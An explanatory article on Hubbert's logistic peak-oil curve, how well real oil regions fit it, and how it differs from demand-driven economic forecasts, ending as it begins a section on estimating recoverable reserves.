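# Hubbert-style models of peak oil production and why they differ from economic forecasts

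## What is being forecast: kinds of oil, reserves and peaks

Peak oil is the point at which oil output from a region or the world reaches the highest level it will ever reach. The idea owes most to M. King Hubbert, an American geophysicist at Shell. In 1956 he sketched bell-shaped curves for the oil output of the United States and of the world. He based each curve on an estimate of how much oil there was to produce, and each had a peak after which output would fall permanently. Forecasters have used variants of his method ever since. Energy agencies and most economists instead estimate how much oil people will want, at what price, and what it will cost to supply. Their peaks are usually later and higher, and some of their forecasts have no peak before 2050.

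Some of the disagreement between Hubbert-style and economic forecasters is about words. Forecasters use "oil" to mean different sets of liquids, and it is easy to assume that a large amount of oil in the ground guarantees high output.

### Amounts and rates

Oil in the ground is usually measured in billions of barrels (Gb), and a barrel holds 159 litres. Output is a rate, usually measured in millions of barrels per day (mb/d). An output of 1 mb/d equals 0.365 Gb a year. According to *Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), a review of the evidence for the UK Energy Research Centre, the world produced 80.7 mb/d of crude oil and related liquids in 2007, or 29.5 Gb over the year. At that rate, the world produced as much oil in ten months as the United Kingdom had in its whole history (24 Gb).

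A large resource does not guarantee a high rate of production. The fuels that could in principle come from oil sands, oil shale, gas and coal far exceed the remaining ordinary crude, but producers can bring them to market only slowly and at high cost. Sorrell and colleagues cite a 2007 estimate that even a crash programme in Canada's oil sands would deliver no more than 5 mb/d by 2030. They see the debate as being much more about the rate of production than the size of the resource.

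### What counts as oil

Crude oil is a mixture of hydrocarbons that is liquid both in its underground reservoir and at the surface. Condensate is very light oil that condenses out of natural gas at surface temperature and pressure. Conventional oil is crude oil and condensate that flow from ordinary reservoirs.

Tight oil sits in rock with such low permeability that the oil hardly flows, so companies drill sideways along the layer and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid (hydraulic fracturing). Tight oil is also called shale oil, which is easily confused with oil shale, a rock containing solid kerogen that yields liquid only at high temperature. Oil sands are sandstone full of bitumen. Operators, mostly in Canada, dig the bitumen out of open pits or loosen it underground with steam.

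Natural gas liquids (NGLs) are light hydrocarbons, such as propane and butane, that come out of the ground with natural gas. Their supply depends more on the gas industry than on the oil industry. A barrel of them holds less energy than a barrel of crude, and refiners can blend only some of them into transport fuel.

All liquids, the broadest total, includes everything above plus biofuels, synthetic fuels from coal or gas, and refinery gains. Refinery gains arise because oil is measured by volume and refined products are on average less dense than crude, so more barrels leave refineries than enter them. The difference was 2.1 mb/d in 2007.

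Sources classify types of oil differently. Sorrell and colleagues count NGLs as conventional oil. The International Energy Agency (IEA), the energy body of the industrialised OECD countries, classifies Venezuela's extra-heavy oil as crude, while the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) classifies it as other liquids. In *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption*, Dittmar (2016) subtracts North American tight oil and oil sands from the EIA's figure for crude and condensate, which comes closest to the definition of conventional oil above.

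The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2025) estimates that world supply of all liquids averaged 106.2 mb/d in 2025, with a monthly record of 109 mb/d in September. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), citing IEA figures, puts supply at 105.4 mb/d in October 2026. Current supply by type of oil is harder to establish. An unofficial online summary, *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)*, gives projections for US tight oil, with output growing by about 1.4 mb/d to 2035, or by a further 2.5 mb/d to some 13 mb/d with the highest investment. This implies a present level of roughly 9 mb/d. The figures below for the other types are older, and they show proportions better than current levels.

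| Category | Output (mb/d) | Year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All liquids | 106.2 | 2025 | IEA |
| Tight oil, United States only | roughly 9 | mid-2020s | inferred from *IEA World Energy Outlook 2025 (WEO-2025)* |
| Conventional oil | 71 | 2014 | Dittmar |
| Natural gas liquids | 10.5 | 2007 | Sorrell and colleagues |
| Oil sands | 1.2 | 2007 | Sorrell and colleagues |

Whether a forecast looks right can depend on which category of oil is counted. By Dittmar's count, conventional output was 72.2 mb/d in 2005, 72.4 in 2010 and 71 in 2014, while output of all liquids rose from 85 to 88 to 93. A forecast that "oil" would stop growing in 2005 was therefore right for conventional oil but wrong for all liquids.

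### Resources, reserves and URR

The resource is all the oil that geologists estimate to exist in a region, including oil nobody has found yet and oil that would cost too much to extract. Reserves are the much smaller part that lies in known fields and that companies can extract with existing technology at a profit. Governments and companies mostly publish a cautious figure, proved reserves (1P), while commercial databases hold a central estimate, proved-plus-probable reserves (2P). Cumulative production is all the oil a region has yielded up to a given date. The ultimately recoverable resource (URR) is all the oil it will ever yield, past output included. The terms fit together in one sum:

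URR = cumulative production + reserves + future reserve growth + oil yet to be found

Reserve growth is the rise over time in the estimated recoverable oil of fields that explorers have already discovered.

Sorrell and colleagues give world figures for the end of 2007, including NGLs. Cumulative production was 1,128 Gb and proved reserves were about 1,240 Gb, for a total of roughly 2,370 Gb. Estimates of the URR ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 Gb, so the world had used 26% of its recoverable oil if the highest estimate is right and 56% if the lowest is. The highest estimate requires reserve growth and new discoveries to add some 1,930 Gb, while the lowest leaves only 872 Gb to produce, which is less than the proved reserves. Anyone who defended the 2,000 Gb estimate must therefore have either counted fewer liquids or doubted around 370 Gb of the reported reserves.

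Such disbelief has some basis, because official reserve figures have been badly wrong in both directions. Dittmar notes that Norway's reserves were listed as 6.8 Gb in 1983, but the country produced 24 Gb over the next thirty years and still had 5.4 Gb in reserve. Mexico reported 51 Gb in 1993. Twenty years later it had extracted 23 Gb and had 10 Gb left, so the original figure was 18 Gb too high.

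The reserves-to-production ratio (R/P) is reserves divided by one year's output. For the world in 2007 it was 1,240 / 29.5, or 42 years. The ratio would equal the time until oil ran out only if output stayed level for that whole period and then stopped abruptly, with no new discoveries or revisions in the meantime.

### Peak, plateau and decline

The peak is the highest annual output of a field, a region or the world. The plateau is the run of years around the peak in which output stays above a chosen share of it. The decline rate is the yearly percentage fall in output after the plateau. In Dittmar's figures, Western Europe's crude output stayed on a plateau near 6.2 mb/d for about five years, began to decline around 2002, and was down to 2.87 mb/d by 2014. Annual declines compound, so a region whose output falls 6% a year produces only 54% as much after ten years.

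The date of a peak also depends on whether output is measured in total or per person. World oil output per person peaked in 1979, at 5.5 barrels a year, but total output has grown a great deal since.

Nobody can be sure of a peak until well afterwards, and a drop in output is weak evidence for one. In January 2026 the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) forecast supply of 108.7 mb/d for the year. Then the war between the United States, Israel and Iran disrupted exports from the Gulf, and from March to September world supply averaged 8 mb/d less than a year earlier. Xinhua reports that the shortfall had narrowed to 2.9 mb/d by October. Depletion did not cause this fall. According to *国际能源署预计第四季度全球石油供应转向过剩* (Cui, 2026), the IEA expects supply to rise by 6.6 mb/d to 108.1 mb/d in 2027, which implies about 101.5 mb/d for 2026. If the forecast holds, supply in 2027 will exceed that of 2025, the highest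 year so far.

### Why output must eventually fall

On a graph of output against time, the area under the curve up to any date is cumulative production. If P is the rate of output and Q is cumulative production, then P = dQ/dt, and Q at time T is the integral of P from the start of production to T. When T is the date production ends, Q equals the URR.

Hubbert based his 1956 paper, *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, on this relation, and Peebles (2017) goes through the steps of his argument in *Development of Hubbert's Peak Oil Theory and Analysis of its Continued Validity*. The production curve must start at zero, before the first well, and return to zero once the resource is exhausted. The area under it cannot exceed the total amount of oil that can be produced. Daniels, Hubbert and Wigner had already given the physical reason for this limit in *Physics Today* in April 1949. Fossil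 fuels took some 500 million years to accumulate, so the stock is fixed on any human timescale, and what remains is the initial amount minus what people have consumed.

It follows that output cannot grow, or even stay level, for ever. At the 2007 rate of 29.5 Gb a year, the world would use up the rest of a 2,000 Gb URR in about 30 years, and the rest of a 4,300 Gb URR in about 107. Optimists and pessimists both accept that output is limited. According to Sorrell and colleagues, they disagree about when conventional output will peak, but there is no serious dispute that it will.

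But the argument settles very little about the path. Take an imaginary region with a URR of 10 Gb:

- Output could rise steadily for 20 years to 0.5 Gb a year and fall back to zero over the next 20.
- It could rise for 10 years to 1 Gb a year, twice as high, and fall to zero over the next 10.
- It could reach 0.5 Gb a year after only 5 years, with an eighth of the oil gone, and then tail off over 35 years.
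- It could rise and fall twice, with 5 Gb under each hump.

The area under the curve is 10 Gb every time, but that doesn't determine the date or height of the peak, the shape of the curve or the number of peaks. Hubbert knew this. His 1949 paper *Energy from Fossil Fuels*, which Peebles quotes, allowed for "one or several maxima" and infinitely many shapes. The single symmetrical bell was an extra assumption. He apparently drew it by hand in 1956, and he first gave it a formula, the slope of the logistic growth curve, in 1959.

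The ceiling on total production can also change. In 1949 Hubbert bounded the area under the production curve by the amount of fuel initially present, which geology determines. Forecasters need the URR, the smaller amount that people will ever find worth extracting. Sorrell and colleagues stress that this depends on economics and technology as much as on geology, so a higher oil price or a better drilling method can raise it during the forecast period.

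### Two families of forecast

A resource-based forecaster dates the peak by combining an estimate of the URR with a rule for spreading it over time. The case for such a rule rests on how oil fields behave. Output from a single field rises and then falls, as pressure drops or water breaks through into the wells. A few giant fields hold most of the oil, and explorers tend to find them early. In 2007 about 110 of the world's 70,000 producing fields gave half of all output, and Ghawar in Saudi Arabia gave 7%. Bentley and colleagues put these facts into a toy model in 2000, which Sorrell and colleagues reproduce. One new field starts up each year, and each is 10% smaller than the last. Eventually the new fields are too small to make up for the decline of the older ones, and the region's output peaks with only about a third of its oil produced and plenty of reserves left. Forecasts of this kind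 tend to give a definite turning point. The oil geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, for instance, wrote in 1998 that world crude output would peak at about 71 mb/d around 2005 and then fall by 2–3% a year.

An economics-driven forecaster uses incomes, car fleets, prices and government policy to estimate how much oil people will want to burn. Supply is then expected to match demand, because a shortfall raises the price, which makes consumers cut back and makes oil that was too expensive to extract worth extracting. The size of the resource matters mainly through its effect on the cost of the next barrel. According to Dittmar's summary, the IEA's 2001 outlook projected that world consumption would grow by about 2% a year to 115 mb/d in 2020, at a fairly stable price below $30 a barrel. Defenders of this approach point to a long record of failed predictions of the end of oil, while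 resource-based forecasters reply that the present state of depletion has no precedent. Sorrell and colleagues place a third group between these two, who expect investment to be the limit because the OPEC exporters have little reason to expand capacity fast enough to keep prices down.

### Supply peaks and demand peaks

A peak can also mean different things in the two families. In a supply peak, producers cannot raise output although buyers would take more at the going price, while in a demand peak, buyers want less although producers could pump more. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?*, from November 2025, describes a demand peak in one scenario, where oil demand peaks at 102 mb/d around 2030 and more than 840 million electric vehicles displace 10 mb/d of oil by 2035. Oman Observer's *Oil & Gas demand to grow until 2050, peak around 2030* reports that in another scenario, which assumes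 only the policies already in force, demand climbs to 113 mb/d by mid-century. (Both figures build on a 2024 base of about 100 mb/d, a narrower count than the supply totals above.) The amount of oil in the ground is the same in both scenarios, and most of the difference between a peak around 2030 and no peak by 2050 comes from policy and how quickly drivers switch to electric vehicles.

Peaks caused by limited supply and by falling demand can look identical on a chart of output, but the price is a better clue. When supply is short, the price rises and companies pursue costlier oil. When demand shrinks, the price falls and companies never extract some of the oil they could have. The URR is then smaller, though nothing underground has changed. Hubbert's 1949 wording also allows for this, since he required the area under the curve to be "equal to or less than" the amount initially present.

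A loss of supply can also set off a fall in demand. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief, reports that the main scenarios in the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* changed little despite the Gulf crisis. But the new edition adds a case in which countries respond to the crisis more forcefully, and oil and gas use declines more steeply.

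## The Hubbert curve and how well real regions fit it

### The 1956 forecast

Hubbert presented his US forecast to an oil-industry meeting in San Antonio in March 1956, and *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* shows how he built it. He began by estimating the URR. Lewis Weeks, a geologist at Standard Oil of New Jersey, had estimated that the country's land area would yield 110 Gb of crude oil. Hubbert raised this to 130 Gb, because the production record of the previous two decades suggested that Weeks's figure was somewhat low, and added 20 Gb for the seabed off Texas, Louisiana and California, for a total of 150 Gb. As a check, he multiplied Wallace Pratt's separate estimate of 170 Gb for all liquid hydrocarbons by crude oil's share of proved reserves (30.0 Gb out of 35.4 Gb) and got 144 Gb.

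He then drew the curve by hand. Each rectangle of the grid on his graph stood for 25 Gb, so a URR of 150 Gb allowed six rectangles under the whole curve. The country had produced 52.5 Gb by the start of 1956, which used up a little more than two. Output had reached 2.42 Gb in 1955 and was still rising, so the peak had to be later and higher. But it could not be much later, because ageing reservoirs give up their oil slowly and the remaining four rectangles also had to cover a long decline. Hubbert found it "almost impossible" to draw a curve that differed much from his own, which peaked at about 1965. In case the estimate was too low, he drew another curve for 200 Gb. The extra 50 Gb equalled eight fields the size of East Texas, one of the largest in the country, but it moved the peak only to about 1970.

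Past growth had limited Hubbert's options. Americans had taken 80 years to produce the first half of those 52.5 Gb and only 16 to produce the second half.

The curve Hubbert drew in 1956 differs slightly from what people now call the Hubbert curve. Jean Laherrère points out in *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2000) that the original has a fatter top than the logistic formula gives. Richard Duncan adds, in a letter titled *Hubbert's graphical-heuristic method (1956)*, that the US curve is not symmetric about its 1970 peak.

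Other forecasters reached dates similar to Hubbert's. According to *Methods of forecasting future oil supply* (Brandt, 2009), an analyst named Ayres predicted in 1953 that US output would peak in 1960 if the URR was 100 Gb and in 1970 if it was 200 Gb. Analysts at the Chase Manhattan Bank published a curve peaking in 1970 a month before Hubbert spoke. *A summary of Adam Brandt’s “Review of Mathematical Models of Future Oil Supply”* (Resilience, 2010) mentions at least seven forecasts from the 1950s that put the US peak between 1963 and 1973. All of them used a URR that turned out too low. The mathematics of the curve explains how so many people could get the total wrong and the date roughly right.

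### The logistic formula

The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst devised the logistic curve in the nineteenth century to describe populations that grow fast and then level off. Hubbert fitted it to cumulative oil discoveries in 1959 and published a full derivation in 1980. Write U for the URR, Q(t) for cumulative production up to year t, tm for the year of the peak, and k for a constant that sets how fast output grows at the start. Then:

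Q(t) = U / (1 + exp(−k(t − tm)))

Long before the peak the exponential term is huge, so Q is close to zero. In the peak year it equals 1, so Q = U/2. Long after the peak it shrinks to nothing and Q approaches U. Yearly output P is the slope of this S-shaped curve. Differentiating, with E as shorthand for the exponential term, gives P = kUE/(1 + E)². Since Q = U/(1 + E) and the share of oil still to be produced is 1 − Q/U = E/(1 + E), the same thing can be written without any reference to time:

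P = kQ(1 − Q/U)

Early on, the bracket is close to 1 and output is roughly kQ, so output and cumulative production both grow exponentially at the rate k. As Q rises, the bracket shrinks and growth slows. A plot of output against Q is a parabola that equals zero at Q = 0 and Q = U. It peaks midway, at Q = U/2, where P = k × U/2 × 1/2 = kU/4. In the logistic model, output therefore always peaks when half the URR has been produced, and the height of the peak depends only on k and U.

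To find how many years remain until the peak, put today's date t0 and today's cumulative production Q0 into the formula for Q(t). Rearranging gives exp(k(tm − t0)) = (U − Q0)/Q0, and taking logarithms gives:

tm − t0 = (1/k) ln((U − Q0)/Q0)

The fraction, N, compares the oil still to come with the oil already produced, and production peaks when N reaches 1. To fit his constants, Hubbert plotted the logarithm of N against time and looked for a straight line, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Understanding Hubbert curve*.

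The US figures for 1956 were Q0 = 52.5 Gb and k = 6% a year. For a URR of 150 Gb, the fraction is 97.5/52.5, or 1.86. Its logarithm is 0.62, and dividing by 0.06 gives 10 years, so output peaks in 1966. For 200 Gb, the fraction is 2.81 and its logarithm is 1.03, which gives 17 years and a peak in 1973. Hubbert's hand-drawn curves had peaked in about 1965 and 1970.

With k at 6% and a URR of 150 Gb, the curve peaks at 2.25 Gb a year, which is less than the country had already produced in 1955. To pass through the actual 1955 output of 2.42 Gb, the curve needs a k of 7.1% for the smaller URR, which puts the peak in late 1964 at about 2.7 Gb. For the larger URR, it needs a k of 6.25%, which puts the peak in mid-1972 at 3.1 Gb. Adjusting k in this way moves neither date by much more than a year.

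Because of the logarithm, the peak date is not very sensitive to the URR. Adding a third to the URR delays the peak by only seven or eight years. In the Oil & Gas Journal's *Hubbert’s model* (2005), Alfred Cavallo, a physicist and energy consultant, writes that a URR of 350 Gb, about twice what Hubbert then thought likely, would have delayed the US peak by 12 years, to 1982. Brandt concludes that simple curves can probably identify the decade of a peak for a given URR, as long as no large shock intervenes. But when very different totals give similar dates, a correct date is poor evidence that the forecaster had the right total.

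### What US output did up to 2008

US output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 Gb, according to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. The date matched Hubbert's curve for a URR of 200 Gb, which he had offered as a generous allowance for error. His preferred figure of 150 Gb gave a peak five years too early. Neither curve matched the height of the peak. A logistic curve with k = 6% and a URR of 200 Gb peaks at 3.0 Gb, and the actual peak was 17% higher.

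Output then fell, with some interruptions, for 38 years, to 1.8 Gb in 2008. Hubbert had predicted a decline, but the actual one was slower, at about 1.7% a year. On the same logistic curve, output falls by an average of 2.7% a year, to 1.2 Gb a year 35 years after the peak. By 2010 the country had produced more than 200 Gb and still had significant reserves.

Some of the extra oil came from places that Hubbert had not counted. AAPG Explorer, the magazine of the American petroleum geologists' association, compares his 200 Gb curve with actual output up to 2000. Output ran slightly above the curve after 1985, and the magazine credits Alaska, which the 1956 estimate left out, and fields far offshore in the Gulf of Mexico. Alaska had yielded 13 Gb by 1997, by Laherrère's count, so it explains part of the excess. This is a fair but partial defence of the method, because anyone forecasting a country's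 output has to allow for regions where nobody has drilled yet.

The shape of the US curve was also partly due to luck. Laherrère notes that US output has matching shoulders on either side of the peak, one in the late 1950s and one in the early 1980s. State regulators caused the earlier one by limiting how much each well could produce, and high prices caused the later one. The two causes were unrelated, but together they made the curve look more symmetric. Transition Culture (2005) describes a study by the energy analyst Robert Hirsch, who saw the top itself as more of a triangular point than a gentle curve.

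After 2008 tight oil reversed the decline, and by 2018 the country was producing more than in 1970.

### What the curve assumes

A forecaster who uses a single logistic curve takes five things for granted:

- Output rises and falls once.
- The fall mirrors the rise.
- The URR stays fixed while the forecast runs.
- Nobody holds output back, so quotas, embargoes, wars and missing pipelines play no part.
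- Prices have no lasting effect. A high price may hurry drilling along for a few years, but output then returns to the same curve.

Hubbert knew that the first of these could fail, because his 1956 paper includes a graph of Illinois. Explorers there found most of what surface geology could reveal within about five years of 1905, and output declined for a quarter of a century. Then they brought in seismographs, and in 1940 the state reached a new peak, about four times as high as the old one. The paper also shows Ohio, where output peaked around 1896 and then slowly declined. Deming complains that Hubbert gave no reason for assuming that the United States would follow Ohio's pattern rather than Illinois's. Ohio itself later departed from that pattern, producing over 27 million barrels in 2019, more than at its peak in the 1890s.

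Deming goes further and argues that a single curve has little or no predictive value once its author admits that several peaks are possible. This seems too strong. A forecaster can have good reason to think a region has no second cycle left, for instance because geologists have explored every promising layer. But that reason has to come from geology, since the early part of the Illinois curve gave no sign of the second peak.

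Even a good fit doesn't show that depletion shaped the curve. Deming cites Pennsylvania's anthracite, a hard coal whose output closely followed a symmetric Hubbert curve. Output fell because demand declined, and plenty of anthracite is still in the ground.

### Why a logistic?

Hubbert gave almost no reason for choosing the logistic curve. In 1959 he wrote only that cumulative production starts slowly, rises more or less exponentially and finally levels off, which is true of many S-shaped curves. His 1980 derivation begins by assuming that output plotted against cumulative production forms a parabola, and the logistic follows from that. A parabola is the simplest hump that starts and ends at zero, but a lopsided hump also meets those conditions and could peak when 30% or 70% of the oil is gone, instead of half.

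Others have since tried to supply the missing reason. Brandt describes a 2006 thought experiment by Rehrl and Friedrich. Geologists learn more about where oil lies from each discovery, so the rate of discovery grows in proportion to what they have already found. But each discovery also leaves less to find, so the rate shrinks in proportion to what remains. Multiplying the two effects produces the logistic equation. Rehrl and Friedrich concede that they chose simple proportions only for their simplicity. The argument also explains discovery rather than output. Output follows discovery on a regular schedule only if companies promptly develop whatever they find, and politics or weak demand can stop them.

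*A critique of Hubbert's model for peak oil* offers a version for production itself. Cumulative production stands in for the size of the oil economy, meaning the equipment, uses and users that past output has built up. A larger oil economy drives growth in production, while production gets harder as the remaining oil dwindles. But cumulative production can never fall, so a barrel burned in 1900 counts for as much as one burned last year, although the wells, lamps and customers of 1900 are long gone.

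The central limit theorem, a result in statistics, is the basis of another popular but weak argument for a bell-shaped production curve. A single die lands on each number equally often, but the total of five dice is middling far more often than extreme, so a graph of many totals looks like a bell. The argument is that the output of many irregular oil fields should likewise add up to a smooth bell. Brandt objects that the theorem requires independent quantities, and oil fields are not independent. They share prices, recessions, pipelines and regulators, and the 1970s oil crises affected producers across the world at the same time. Even if fields were independent, a region's total output would still depend on when they start up. If companies open them in two bursts, adding more fields won't turn two humps into one. The theorem also leads to the Gaussian, or normal, curve, which is a different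 bell from the logistic.

Mohr and Evans took a more careful approach in *Peak Oil*. They simulated discovery year by year, gave each year's discoveries a growing number of wells, let each well's output decline exponentially, and added up the results. World production followed a slightly lopsided bell that closely resembled a Hubbert curve, which they took as support for Hubbert. However, their formula for how exploration technology improves is itself a logistic curve in another notation, so they built some of the bell shape into the model. Simulations also differ on whether output rises or falls faster. In Mohr and Evans's model it rises faster, but Brandt reports that in a 2005 model by Bardi it falls somewhat faster than it rises, and the difference grows when Bardi adds realistic detail.

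No law of nature underlies the logistic, as Cavallo says, so it is useful as a rule of thumb only if past output reliably identifies the right curve. Cavallo tested this by fitting logistic curves to US output from 1911 to 1961, the data that Hubbert used for a 1962 forecast with a URR of 170 Gb. For URRs from 150 to 600 Gb, the fit ranged from 0.9991 to 0.9946, where 1 is perfect, so a URR of 600 Gb described the past almost as well as one of 150 Gb. The best fit, at 150 Gb, put the peak in 1964, which was too early.

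Past output isn't enough to choose between types of bell curve, either. Bartlett, in *An Analysis of U.S. and World Oil Production Patterns Using Hubbert-Style Curves*, found no clear preference between the logistic and the Gaussian. But two curves that match past output can diverge afterwards. Laherrère shows how far they can diverge by using the point of inflection, the year in which output grows by the largest amount. Output at that point is two-thirds of its eventual peak on a logistic curve and about 61% on a Gaussian curve. The year is hard to identify in US data because the Depression and regulators disrupted production, so he tried three different years.

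| Assumed year of fastest growth | Logistic: peak and URR | Gaussian: peak and URR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 1967, 150 Gb | about 1980, 250 Gb |
| 1952 | 1970, 175 Gb | 1983, 275 Gb |
| 1956 | 1975, 230 Gb | about 1990, 360 Gb |

Only someone who already knew about the 1970 peak would have picked out the logistic row for 1952, impressive as it looks. Laherrère says that Hubbert's success came more from his knowledge of discoveries and the URR than from the shape of the curve.

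### How often regions follow a bell

The best evidence on real regions comes from Brandt's *Testing Hubbert* (2007), whose results his 2009 review repeats. Brandt collected 139 production curves for US states and regions, countries, and groups of countries. He fitted three shapes to each curve: a Gaussian bell, a straight-line rise and fall, and an exponential rise and fall that meet in a sharp point. Each shape had a symmetric and an asymmetric version, making six models. He compared them using Akaike's Information Criterion, which scores closeness of fit but penalises extra parameters, because a more flexible curve will always fit the data more closely. He did not include the logistic curve, but it is so close to the Gaussian that his results for the Gaussian should roughly apply to it.

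Oil production in most regions rises and falls in some simple way. Only 16 of the 139 regions clearly failed to match any of the six models. When Brandt allowed only symmetric shapes, the bell fitted best in 59 regions, fewer than half, compared with 26 each for the straight lines and the exponentials. When he also allowed asymmetric shapes, the asymmetric exponential came first with 25 regions, followed by the asymmetric bell with 14.

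This is decent evidence that output peaks and declines, but weak evidence for any particular curve. The sample also has limits, though they probably don't favor any one model. Brandt lacked data for geological basins, so he used political borders. Some of his regions also lie inside others, so the 139 curves are not independent.

The results on symmetry are more one-sided. In 67 of the 74 regions past their peak, production had risen faster than it was falling. Weighted by production, the average rise was about 6% a year and the average fall about 2%. The median region was declining by 2.6% a year, and Mohr and Evans put Brandt's median gap between the rates of rise and decline at 5 percentage points.

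Part of that gap comes from the way he measured it. Brandt's rate of increase, as Mohr and Evans describe it, starts from the year in which a region produced a single barrel, so it includes the early years when output doubles from almost nothing. His rate of decrease covers only the years since the peak, when even a symmetric bell curve falls slowly at first. The US logistic curve with a URR of 200 Gb is symmetric, yet its output grows by an average of 4.8% a year from 1859 to the peak in 1973 and falls by only 2.7% a year over the next 35 years. A gap of about two percentage points would therefore appear without any real asymmetry.

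The observed gap is about twice as large, so some asymmetry is probably real. This is consistent with Hubbert's 1956 prediction that better recovery methods would probably slow the decline but do little to postpone the peak. Brandt mentions a related explanation by Renshaw, who pointed out in 1981 that companies reach the more difficult oil later and extract it more slowly, which mainly slows the decline.

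### Is half the oil gone at the peak?

If the decline is slower than the rise, more than half of the recoverable oil should usually remain at the peak. But the direct evidence seems closer to Hubbert's prediction that half remains. PFC Energy, a consultancy, studied 18 countries past their peak and found that they had produced 54% of their URR on average when decline began, with most between 40% and 60%.

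There are two reasons to think the true share is lower. First, PFC measured it at the start of decline, and a country that spends several years on a plateau produces a lot of oil between its highest year and that point. Second, estimates of URR tend to grow. In Brandt's example, a region that seems to have peaked at 54% of its URR turns out to have peaked at 49% after the URR is revised upwards.

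Resilience's *M. King Hubbert's Lower 48 Prediction Revisited* reports that oil production in the Lower 48, the US states without Alaska and Hawaii, peaked at 48.5% of the region's URR. Defenders of the half-way rule often quote this figure, but it probably isn't an independent test of the rule. The URR seems to come from Hubbert linearization, which extrapolates a straight line that only a logistic curve would follow, and a logistic curve always peaks at 50%.

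The San Joaquin Valley in California shows that the rule can be badly misleading. In *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY-1* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), the oil-resource analyst Richard Nehring reconstructed what forecasters could have known about the valley in 1964. It looked like a model case. Output had peaked at 161 million barrels a year in 1945, stayed high until 1956 and then begun to decline. New discoveries had almost stopped. Estimates of the URR came to 8 Gb, or 9.5 Gb after a correction for growth in the newer fields. The valley had produced 49% of the higher estimate by the end of the plateau.

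A Hubbert-style forecast made in 1964 would have predicted that annual output would fall to between 58 and 83 million barrels by 1980. Instead, output began to climb in the mid-1970s and reached 245 million barrels in 1982, one and a half times the old peak. By then the valley had produced 8.7 Gb, more than the lower estimate of what it would ever produce. Nearly all the additional oil came from giant fields discovered by 1911, and none came from a new oil province. By 2000 the known total had grown to 16 Gb, and by that measure the valley had produced only 19% of its oil by 1945.

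In 1964 nobody could have told from the production curve that the apparent half-way point was wrong. The rule that production peaks at the half-way point works if the estimate of the ultimately recoverable resource (URR) is right, and in this case the estimate was off by half.

### Does the curve work where it should?

Defenders of the Hubbert curve, such as Laherrère, reply that critics apply it to the wrong places. Laherrère says a single curve suits a region only if it has many fields, so that their irregularities even out. Exploration and production must also run their course without much interference from politics or economics, which rules out the OPEC members of the Persian Gulf. And the region should be one geological domain, regardless of political borders. He thinks most countries need several curves added together.

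These conditions explain some failures. Alaska has only a handful of important fields, and they couldn't deliver oil to market until a pipeline was ready, so output rose sharply and then declined along a very different path. In the United Kingdom, companies brought several giant North Sea fields into production at nearly the same time. Output peaked in 1985, fell, and rose to another peak in the late 1990s. Laherrère fitted two curves to this pattern and forecast in 2000 that UK production would be declining by 2001. This agrees well with Dittmar's finding that production in Western Europe as a whole began to decline around 2002.

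The Soviet Union should have been an even better case. It had a huge number of fields, and Laherrère considers its industry to have been free of economic interference until 1990. Using only data up to 1980, he gets a peak in 1988 and a URR of 200 Gb. Output actually peaked in 1985, only three years earlier, and the curve that best fits the data up to 1997 has a URR of 170 Gb. But he calls the overall fit poor, and it got worse when oil output fell with the Soviet collapse. In 2000 he expected the decline to continue along the curve, but output in the former Soviet states recovered strongly over the following decade.

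The San Joaquin Valley is harder to dismiss as an exception. It is a single basin, and growth in old fields caused its second peak, not an embargo or a quota. It may have too few fields for the curve to fit, since eight giant fields held nearly three-quarters of its known oil in 2000. But nobody has said how many fields are enough, so this explanation is easy to invoke after a forecast has failed.

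The Lower 48, the region that made the curve famous, has plenty of fields but fails Laherrère's other two conditions. It contains many separate basins, and regulators restricted its output. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil in the largest producing state, and similar bodies elsewhere held production to what the market would take at a good price. Cavallo reports that in 1962 the United States produced 7.1 mb/d and had another 3.6 mb/d of idle capacity. On those figures, producers could have raised output by half without drilling new wells, at a time when Hubbert was predicting a peak within about ten years.

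Hubbert was still right, and Cavallo thinks the reasons were largely economic. Markets were stable, and producers made good profits at prices consumers could afford. US demand for oil grew by 4.7% a year in the 1950s and about 3.9% a year in the 1960s. Imports were cheap and easy to get, so when domestic output stopped keeping up with demand, buyers turned to foreign oil. Imports rose from 15.6% of US demand in 1958 to about 27% in 1972.

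By a rough calculation, if US output had grown by 3.9% a year from 1962 and capacity had stayed the same, producers would have used up their idle capacity around 1973. If demand had grown by 2% a year, it would have taken until the early 1980s. Capacity did change, and discoveries of large fields had fallen from about five a year in the late 1940s to one a year in the 1950s, so geology clearly played a part. But the date of the US peak also depended on how fast Americans were buying cars, and Hubbert's curve has no term for that. Cavallo concludes that the curve is better treated as an econometric model that works while certain market conditions last.

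## Estimating how much oil a region will ever yield

Every Hubbert-style forecast depends on a region's ultimately recoverable resources (URR), which nobody can measure until production ends. Estimates can be far off, as the San Joaquin Valley shows. Forecasters add up the oil that companies have already found, then estimate how much more will turn up in both new and old fields. The first step causes almost as much disagreement as the second.

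### Proved and probable reserves

A company that has drilled a few wells into a new field can only give a range for how much oil it will extract. Under the usual convention, described in *UKERC Review of Evidence for Global Oil Depletion* (Sorrell and Speirs, 2009), proved reserves (1P) are the amount the company has a 90% chance of at least matching in profitable extraction. The chance is 50% for proved and probable reserves combined (2P), and 10% when possible reserves are also included (3P). US stock-market rules have traditionally had companies disclose only the proved figure.

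The sum of several fields' proved reserves is an even more conservative estimate than the individual figures. If ten fields each have a 90% chance of yielding at least 1 Gb, the chance that they yield at least 10 Gb together is well above 90%, because better fields will usually offset a few disappointing ones. A country's total proved (1P) reserves are therefore a very low estimate of what its fields will yield, if its companies report honestly.

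Analysts also have to choose which year to assign a revision to. Suppose explorers find a field in 1965. The company books 1 Gb as proved, while its engineers privately expect 2 Gb. Over the next thirty years, more drilling shows that the field will yield 3 Gb. The published 1P statistics show 1 Gb of discoveries in 1965 and another 2 Gb added gradually up to 1995, although nobody has found another field. Backdating assigns all 3 Gb to 1965.

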